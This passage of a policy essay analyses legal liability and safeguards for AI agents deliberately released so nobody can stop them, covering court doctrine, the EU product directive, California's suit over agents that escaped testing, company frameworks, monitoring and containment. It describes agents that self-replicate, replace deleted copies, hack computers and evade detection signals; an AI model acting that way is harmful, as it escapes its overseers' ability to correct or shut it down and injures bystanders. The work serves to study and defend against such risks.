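Suppose the programmer's agent has done $10 million of damage and a court has ruled against her. If all she owns is $40,000 in savings, the victims will recover less than half a cent for each dollar they lost. If she had released the agent anonymously, they might not have found her to sue.

The agent may have more money than the programmer, but that money can be hard to take. Qu and colleagues explain that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain itself. The programmer also no longer has the keys. Some stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency, have an issuer that can freeze them, and a court could order the issuer to do it. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a court could have it frozen only if the agent moved it to an exchange.

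Anyone who receives a share of the agent's earnings is easier to pursue legally. Qu and colleagues expect designs that pay their makers to come first. If they do, early victims may find someone who is still collecting money. The payments would also be evidence of who released the agent.

Proof gets harder with time, because an agent that has rewritten its strategy and produced several generations of copies may behave very differently from the one the programmer started. Hu and Fangting cite a harder case, in which an agent plans a crime and hires people for small tasks without telling them what the tasks are for. None of the workers has the knowledge or intent that criminal law usually requires, and the agent isn't a person who can have either.

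These difficulties give victims a strong reason to sue the developer or the host instead, because those parties usually have more money and a known address.

### When someone else's act breaks the chain

The developer will say that it only published a model, and that the programmer chose to build an unstoppable agent with it. Lawyers call her choice an intervening act. Traditionally, a third party's deliberate act often broke the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar uses it to break into the house next door, the neighbour's claim is against the burglar.

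The chain of causation doesn't break if the third party's act is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), officers who were supposed to be supervising young offenders on an English island went to bed, and some of the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, even though the boys had acted deliberately, because the officers should have expected an escape by boat.

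Whether the developer is more like the man with the ladder or the sleeping officers depends on the model and what the developer knew. If the developer's own tests showed that the model would keep copies of itself running for anyone who asked, one of the main dangers of publishing the model is that someone will release it. A developer would also struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen a release, now that projects such as Automaton openly advertise agents that need no human.

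Foreseeing a release isn't enough to make the developer liable, just as car makers aren't liable merely because they know some drivers will speed. The victim must also show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as training the model more thoroughly to refuse or delaying publication, and that this would have prevented the harm. The developer could argue that the programmer would have downloaded a rival's model instead. This argument is fairly strong if ten equally capable models were available that week, but weak if this one was the first that could survive takedowns.

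A hosting company's liability depends largely on when it learned about the agent. A company with a million customers can't be expected to guess that one of them is not run by a human. But if a hospital sends the company proof on Tuesday that one of the company's servers is attacking patients' records, and the company does nothing until Friday, any damage on Thursday was foreseeable and the company could have stopped that copy. The company might still argue that another copy would have continued the attack from elsewhere, which would often be true of an agent that has spread widely. In some places, special protections for internet companies could also limit the claim.

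### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

A pending case, California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, may show how readily a court will call an AI agent's behaviour foreseeable. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during testing that it builds into its public models
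- the company knew that these models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably
- in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers

If the last allegation is true, it will be hard for OpenAI to claim the break-in was a surprise. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen passwords and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI couldn't have foreseen that particular flaw, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen.

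OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point might help show that OpenAI was as careful as its competitors, but it doesn't help on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every lab has identified.

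The break-in was not a deliberate release. OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, but it meant to keep the agents inside an isolated environment and didn't choose to give up the ability to stop them. The complaint itself says the agents "should have been contained". OpenAI's agents are closer to the trading firm's agent than to the programmer's.

The case can settle only so much about releases, because no outsider acted between OpenAI's tests and the attack, so the company has no human intervening act to blame. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". If a court agrees, a developer couldn't escape liability by saying that an agent acted on its own, but it could still blame the programmer.

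California is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, rather than ordinary damages. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI allegedly misled.

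The complaint uses the phrase "loss of control" repeatedly, but neither legal ground depends on it. Other states' attorneys general also left the cause open in an August letter to Altman, which blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products are safe (City & State PA, 2026).

### Europe's new rules on defective products

In the EU, a victim may be able to sue the developer without proving that it was careless, because the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software and AI systems, whether downloaded or used online, while the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product.

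The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A model published in October 2026 would therefore probably stay under the old rules, even if a released agent used it to hurt someone in 2028. Each EU country also has to pass its own law to implement the directive. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

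Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also helped to cause the damage. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security hole. If the model was defective, the programmer's destruction of her keys does not reduce the developer's liability. When several manufacturers or sellers are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

The victim must first show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A model that breaks into computers when someone has only told it to trade looks defective, but a court might find no defect in a model that copies itself because someone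 told it to.

The developer could also argue that destroying the keys isn't a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Releasing an agent isn't generally illegal in the EU, and each real project that does it makes it more predictable, so this argument is getting weaker.

Judges can order the developer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that a defect, or its link to the damage, would be excessively difficult to prove, judges must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. These rules help only once the victim knows which model the agent runs on. The programmer and the developer may both lack any record of what the agent did.

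The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting software on a public website doesn't make it commercial, but charging for it does, and collecting personal data in exchange usually does too. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as open source.

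A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, that were still within its control. The directive treats a manufacturer as having control if it can supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can usually do so, but one that publishes an open-weight model can't force anyone to install a fix. Under the directive, a developer that has given up control therefore has less responsibility for later defects, but it can still be liable for a flaw that existed at publication.

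Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. Purely financial losses aren't covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses of their own AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay if a defect injures someone, but not merely because the agent made a bad trade.

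Companies that only rent out servers are mostly outside the directive too, since an ordinary server isn't defective just because a dangerous agent runs on it. If nobody is liable, or whoever is liable can't pay, countries may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A fund paid for by developers and hosts would suit cases where the person who released the agent has disappeared.

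Claims also expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that take a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, and under the directive an AI system's continued learning can count as one. But if an agent rewrites itself in 2035, the change would be outside the developer's control, so the victim might have no one to sue even though the new period is still running.

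A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate over liability, including for harm during testing. The product rules would generally not cover a break-in by a model that its developer is still testing. In October, lawmakers in the European Parliament were split over whether to try again to pass AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

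### One injury and two defendants

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model for free in January 2027 to attract customers to its paid service. The company's tests had shown that the model sometimes breaks into computers without being asked. The programmer uses this model for her agent, tells it to trade and keep copies of itself running, and destroys the keys.

In May, one copy breaks into a home computer in Cork, Ireland, to get more computing power. It closes a program that was monitoring the owner's blood sugar, so no alarm sounds, and he spends a month in hospital. His injury costs him €200,000. He also loses €30,000 that week on a token whose price the agent had crashed.

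He sues both the programmer and the developer. He has a good negligence claim against the programmer for the injury, because she gave up any means of stopping an agent she couldn't fully predict. He probably can't use the product directive against her, because she was trading with her own savings and not as a business. The developer is probably liable under the directive, since people don't expect a model to break into computers when told to trade. He is unlikely to recover the €30,000 through either claim.

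If both are liable for the whole injury and the programmer has only €40,000, the injured person can collect the full €200,000 from the developer. The developer can then try to recover some of it from the programmer under national law, but can't get back more than she has.

The result changes if the facts do:

| Change to the facts | Can anyone stop the agent? | Person or firm that started it | Developer |
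|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Probably negligent | Probably liable for a defect |
| The programmer kept a working key but never checked on the agent | Yes | Probably still negligent | The same |
| She told the agent to break into computers | No | Liable, and probably guilty of a crime | Liable only if the model should have refused |
| She retrained the model to remove strong safeguards against hacking | No | Probably negligent | Probably not liable |
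| A university published the model for research, not as a business | No | Probably negligent | Outside the directive, so he must prove negligence |
| The trading firm built the agent for its business, and it escaped | No | Probably liable without proof of fault | Probably liable for a defect |

In the second row, nobody has lost control of the agent in Bengio's sense, but the man's claims are almost the same as in the first row. In the other rows, nobody can stop the agent, but the programmer may or may not have committed a crime, and the developer may owe all of the damages or none. These outcomes depend much more on the programmer's intent, what each defendant could foresee, and whether the model was defective than on whether a court calls the case loss of control.

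Whether the programmer can recall the agent can still affect how much they owe. The programmer might have used a working key to stop the agent after the first injury, but an agent that nobody can stop may injure fifty more people.

As the last row shows, the man could sue the trading firm under the directive without proving that it was careless, because a business that builds a product for its own use can count as its manufacturer. He would have to prove that the programmer was careless, even though she released her agent on purpose and the firm lost its agent by accident.

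## Which safeguards work against deliberate release

A court can compensate the man in Cork, but it can't stop the agent that injured him. Stopping the agent requires safeguards, and in January 2025 Bengio reported "little work studying or designing safeguards against intentional loss of control".

### Between two kinds of safeguard

The programmer could use a model hosted on its developer's servers instead of downloading an open-weight one. Suppose she asks for an agent that will trade with her savings, pay for its own servers and keep copies running in three countries. Safeguards against misuse are designed to detect harmful requests and harmful users, and would find neither here. She has no criminal record and pays with her own card, and plenty of people trade, pay hosting bills automatically and keep backups abroad in case a data centre burns down.

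Safeguards against misalignment are designed to detect a model that works against the people in charge of it and to alert those people. They offer little protection when the agent is obedient and the person in charge wants to give up control of it. An off switch also offers little protection if the person who holds it wants to get rid of it.

Malicious releasers are easier to catch. If someone asks a model for an agent that will disable hospital computers, the model can refuse because of the harm to the hospital, without considering whether the agent could be recalled. Safeguards are weakest against people who mean no harm, including most of those behind the real projects so far.

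Most work since Bengio's remark still starts from an AI that misbehaves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing frameworks focus on loss of control caused by misaligned models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. It is also still hard to judge when a model is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory. The most useful new work for dealing with deliberate release is about finding and containing agents that are already loose, although it was written mainly with escapes in mind.

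### The companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's code. The framework defines loss of control in nearly the same words as the code, so its definition probably covers the programmer's agent too.

The trouble starts with the framework's three tiers, which rank models by their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential for unauthorised action:

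- At Tier 1 a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts.
- At Tier 2 it roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection.
- At Tier 3 it outdoes the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. One example is a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures".

None of OpenAI's tiers mentions a user who gives up control. Deception is also a poor guide to this danger, because an agent can trade openly and answer every question truthfully but still be impossible to stop. A release doesn't require the world's best expert either, as the small version of Qwen that copied itself showed. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, so it could still add a measure of how long a model can keep itself running when someone tells it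 to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has firmer consequences. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development. But the tracked categories were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which left out autonomous replication, the ability a releaser most needs a model to have. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI made it a research category, meaning a risk that OpenAI didn't yet understand or couldn't yet test well.

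OpenAI is now revising this framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, sets out stronger isolation, alignment training and monitoring, mostly for the company's own research. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent trading with its owner's money does none of these, at least at first. For products that outsiders use, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, has a section on protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale", and the programmer's case falls between those two categories.

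*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, cites Google DeepMind's commitment to assess capabilities that could help an AI "undermine human control". Testing what a model can do is as relevant to deliberate release as to escape, but its value as a safeguard depends on how the company responds to a worrying result. If the company only watched more closely for disobedient models, it would miss an obedient one that a programmer had released deliberately.

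The evidence about Anthropic is less direct. Carlucci and colleagues combined its Responsible Scaling Policy with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, other company documents and enacted law to work out how a typical developer controls the coding agents it uses internally. They found a fair amount of detail on access controls, isolated environments, monitoring and code review, all of which protect the developer's own systems. They didn't study customers, so their findings can't show that Anthropic has no safeguard against deliberate release.

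One of their findings still matters for releases. The documents name someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but nobody with the authority to narrow it or to pause or restrict the agent. Carlucci and colleagues point out that such people may exist without the public knowing, but a hosting company that discovers a released agent needs to know whom to call.

### An order to ignore all later orders

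Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft intends the code to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

Suppose the programmer tells a model trained on this code to ignore everything that anyone, including her, says to it from now on. Putting human control first doesn't settle whether the model should obey, because she is exercising human control by giving the order, but obeying it would end that control.

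A model told to ignore later stop commands could obey, refuse the whole job, or do the job but still stop when the user tells it to. The last option seems clearly best. The user loses nothing if she never changes her mind, and if she does, she'll be glad she can still stop the model.

People sometimes have good reasons to limit their own later orders. A gambler might tell the agent that manages her savings to release no more than €50 a week, even if she asks for more. A company might tell its agent to ignore messages without a password, since anyone can pretend to be the boss. Neither restriction requires an agent that can't be stopped. The gambler could still switch hers off at any time, as long as the money stayed locked up. So a user should be able to restrict what later orders can make an agent do, but not to make the agent impossible to stop. Somebody has to decide in advance who may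 give the stop command, because competitors would switch off each other's agents if everyone could.

A model's willingness to accept shutdown doesn't help if nobody can send the command. The programmer doesn't have to order her agent to ignore her, because she can destroy the keys instead. Before starting a long job, a model could ask who will be able to stop it and how, and decline if nobody will. That would catch releasers who are open about their plans, but not someone who keeps a key at first and destroys it a month later.

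The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, not the ones Microsoft hosts for other developers, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. If the programmer ran another company's model on Microsoft's servers, the relevant rules would be Microsoft's terms for business customers. These require customers whose applications act autonomously to detect fraudulent users and control the actions taken. An owner who has destroyed her keys to an application can't control what it does, so Microsoft would have grounds to close her account without having to show that she meant harm.

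### Comparing the measures

| Who applies it | Measure | What it can stop | Cost to legitimate users | Does it survive open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refusing to run without a means of recall | Releases on the developer's own service | Refusals of some harmless requests | No |
| Developer | Monitoring use | Agents on its service that seem to have no owner | Less privacy, false alarms, higher prices | No |
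| Developer | Restricting access or withholding weights | Releases by people without access | Researchers and small firms lose access too | Only until publication |
| Developer | Leaving dangerous skills out of training | Agents that depend on those skills | A less useful model | Partly |
| Host | Customer checks | Anonymous releases | Paperwork and less privacy | Yes, on rented computers |
| Host | Cutting off computing or payments | The copies or accounts that the host serves | Wrongful shutdowns | Yes, on rented computers |
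| Standard-setter | Agent identifiers and a responsible owner | Ownerless agents, wherever others check | Registration and less anonymity | Yes, if hosts and businesses check |
| Standard-setter | Expiry dates | Abandoned agents | Regular renewals | Yes, if hosts enforce them |
| Government | Detection and response plans | Agents that are already loose | Surveillance and possible outages | Yes, but less well on private computers |

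### Developers

A model should refuse to help create an agent with the combination of funding itself, copying itself and answering to nobody. It should not refuse to make backups abroad, which is ordinary work for many system administrators. Models already refuse some related work, as GPT-5.4 often did in the tests of self-copying, but those tests involved a request to hack, which the programmer doesn't make. Anyone with modest skill and computing power can also train refusals out of an open-weight model.

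Monitoring can detect patterns that a single request doesn't show, such as an account that has run day and night for months without a message from a person. Many innocent agents fit that pattern too. If 100 of a developer's million customers run agents that only the developer can stop, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 releasers and 9,999 other people. Closing all those accounts would be indefensible, but the developer could ask each customer to pause and restart the agent. An honest owner can do that in a minute, but a releaser who kept no keys to the agent can't.

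Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new research monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If monitoring customers required the same proportion, an agent that uses $168 of computing a week would cost about $34 more per week to run. A lighter check for signs of ownership should be much cheaper than looking for a hacker at every step.

Restricting access helps mainly against people with something to hide, and the programmer would pass an identity check. Withholding the model's weights would have stopped her from downloading it, but it would also have stopped everyone else. That protection lasts only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

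Leaving dangerous skills out of a model is a safeguard that doesn't depend on who is asking or why. Barrett and colleagues describe a line of research that traces loss of control to dangerous capabilities and proposes to control or limit them. This is the developer's best option for an open-weight model, because someone who wanted to release it as an autonomous AI would have to teach it the missing skills, which usually takes more work than removing a refusal. The approach suits hacking better than self-copying, because keeping a copy running on a rented server mostly takes ordinary system administration skills, which customers pay to have in a model.

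### Hosts

An agent needs a computer to run on, whoever trained its model, so hosting companies can act against a released agent even when the developer of an open-weight model can't. The hosting market is also fairly concentrated. Bengio put three companies' share of cloud computing services at 67%. If those three adopted strict rules, it would be much harder to run released agents, but a third of the market would remain, and a single lenient company is enough to keep a copy running. Each company also has a commercial reason not to be the strictest.

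A host that checks its customers' identities knows whom to contact when something goes wrong. The checks might also have deterred the programmer, who would have known that an angry victim could find her. They do the most harm to people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist in a dictatorship who rents a server to publish from. A host could limit the checks to customers whose software rents further servers by itself, which few journalists need.

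Cutting off an agent by mistake can cause large losses, so hosts should freeze an agent before they consider deleting it. If a host freezes a clinic's booking agent at nine and the manager shows by ten that she can stop it herself, the clinic loses an hour of bookings. Freezing also preserves the agent's memory and records for investigators. A payment company can also freeze an account, but the account may hold somebody's life savings, so the owner needs a quick route to a court.

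### Owners and expiry dates

A standard agent identifier could make these checks easier. Like a car's number plate, it would link the agent to a person or company responsible for it. Hosts, exchanges and marketplaces would refuse to deal with agents that don't have one.

That owner should have a duty to keep the agent stoppable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, asks governments to require developers, model hosts, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". This rule is sensible for most purposes, but read literally, it would stop applying to the programmer when she destroyed her keys. The duty should last until another named owner accepts the agent or somebody shuts it down. Owners could also name a successor, so that the agent still has an owner after they die.

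An expiry date limits the damage if an owner breaks this rule. Suppose hosts stop every agent after 30 days unless its owner renews it. If the owner walks away at a random point in that period, the agent runs for another 15 days on average. A person has to do the renewal, since an agent that pays for its own hosting could presumably also renew itself. Owners will sometimes forget, and a researcher who is out of contact for a month may return to find that her agent has stopped recording data. Reminders would help, as would longer periods for agents that can do little harm.

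Some people have honest reasons for wanting an agent that nobody can tamper with, but such an agent can still have an off switch. TEE_HEE's builders gave up the ability to tamper with their agent for a week but kept the ability to stop it. An owner who wants to prove that she isn't secretly writing an agent's posts could give a trustee a key that can only stop the agent. She would have to trust the trustee not to use it frivolously, but that seems a small drawback, and the arrangement removes the best reason for giving up recall altogether.

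These rules all depend on other people checking. An agent that runs on the programmer's own computers and deals only with people who don't ask for a number would avoid all of them.

### Finding a released agent

Governments have to plan for releases that everyone else fails to stop, which starts with detecting them. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts on intelligence, cybersecurity and AI, and listed 12 traces that an out-of-control AI might leave. They considered two dangers, neither of which involves deliberate release by a person: an agent that escapes and gathers resources, and one that exceeds its role inside an organisation.

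Bollinger and colleagues prioritize three detection methods, two of which work less well after a deliberate release. One is to collect conversations that users have posted online, but the programmer's agent has no user, so only the people it deals with could post any. Another is to compare what an AI tells its operator with what it is actually doing, which is difficult without an operator. The third, looking for unexpected connections and copies on new servers, works equally well for both agents. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method as hard to carry out from outside but highly feasible with a regulator's access.

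The most promising place to watch for released agents is at the companies that run models for other people. An agent that uses one of the most capable models has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few providers. The providers can see this traffic, but they aren't the organisations now watching for AI safety risks, so Bollinger and colleagues call for formal data-sharing between them and independent monitors. This would let outsiders see more of what ordinary customers do, although a monitor could start with traffic patterns and ask for content only when something looks wrong. An agent that runs entirely on private computers is much harder for anyone to observe.

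Governments also need to decide how worried to be about such agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, such as deception and self-preserving behaviour, and warning levels from 0 to 5. The indicators concern what the AI does, so the programmer's agent would show self-preserving behaviour whenever it replaced a deleted copy. However, one of the indicators is "unauthorized resource acquisition". The trading firm's agent meets it by renting servers that nobody approved, but the programmer's agent can rent the same servers without meeting it, because she gave her approval. For this indicator, permission should count only if somebody can still withdraw it, which would give both agents the same score.

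### Containing it

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a sequence close to the one that security teams already use for computer break-ins. It works for both of the invented agents:

1. *Detection.* A host in Finland deletes an agent that has stopped paying, and sees it reappear on another server.
2. *Verification.* The host asks the registered owner to pause the agent. If no owner can, the host alerts the authorities and other hosts.
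3. *Containment.* All the hosts freeze their copies at the same hour. If they took turns, the copies still running could replace the frozen ones.
4. *Neutralisation.* Investigators look for inactive copies before anyone lifts the freeze. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting it too early puts everyone back where they started.
5. *Recovery.* Hosts restore the services they interrupted, and courts return any stolen money.

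None of these steps requires knowing whether the agent escaped or somebody released it, but that does affect how much help the responders get. The trading firm wants its money back and will probably hand over its code and records. The programmer may be hiding, or may regret what she did and be as keen to help as Morris was.

Gruetzemacher divides incidents by cause into *adversarial* ones, where an AI intentionally undermines human control, and *accidental* ones, such as trading agents that set each other off faster than people can react. Neither description quite fits a release, but the reason for the division is still helpful. An adversarial system adapts to what responders do, so they need a planned series of increasingly severe steps. An accident ends when the connection between its parts is broken, so an automatic cut-off may be enough. The programmer's agent replaces deleted copies,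 so responders should treat it as adversarial even though it is only following instructions. If she had released one that only traded until its money ran out, a cut-off would probably have been enough.

The most severe steps on Gruetzemacher's scale are meant for catastrophes, when governments shut down power supplies and accept terrible damage to prevent something worse. Stopping a trading agent would not justify them. The steps at the bottom of the scale, enhanced monitoring and isolating particular systems, are about right while the agent is small, which is a good reason to find it early.

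Automatic cut-offs are the easiest safeguard to prepare. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Gruetzemacher argues that similar devices for AI could be in place now with little political difficulty. Hosts might agree, for example, to freeze an agent on all their networks within an hour if it reappears on three of them after deletion and no owner can pause it. A company with an aggressive backup system could trigger the freeze by mistake, but it could end the freeze by showing that it can stop its own software.

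Developers can help respond to a released agent even when it isn't running on their servers. OpenAI's incident plan accepts reports from users, regulators and the press, and covers activity outside its own platform. If a hospital reported an agent running on an open-weight OpenAI model, the company couldn't switch it off, but it could tell the hosts what the model can do and how it tends to behave when a copy disappears. Otherwise, the people trying to find the agent would have to learn this by observing it.
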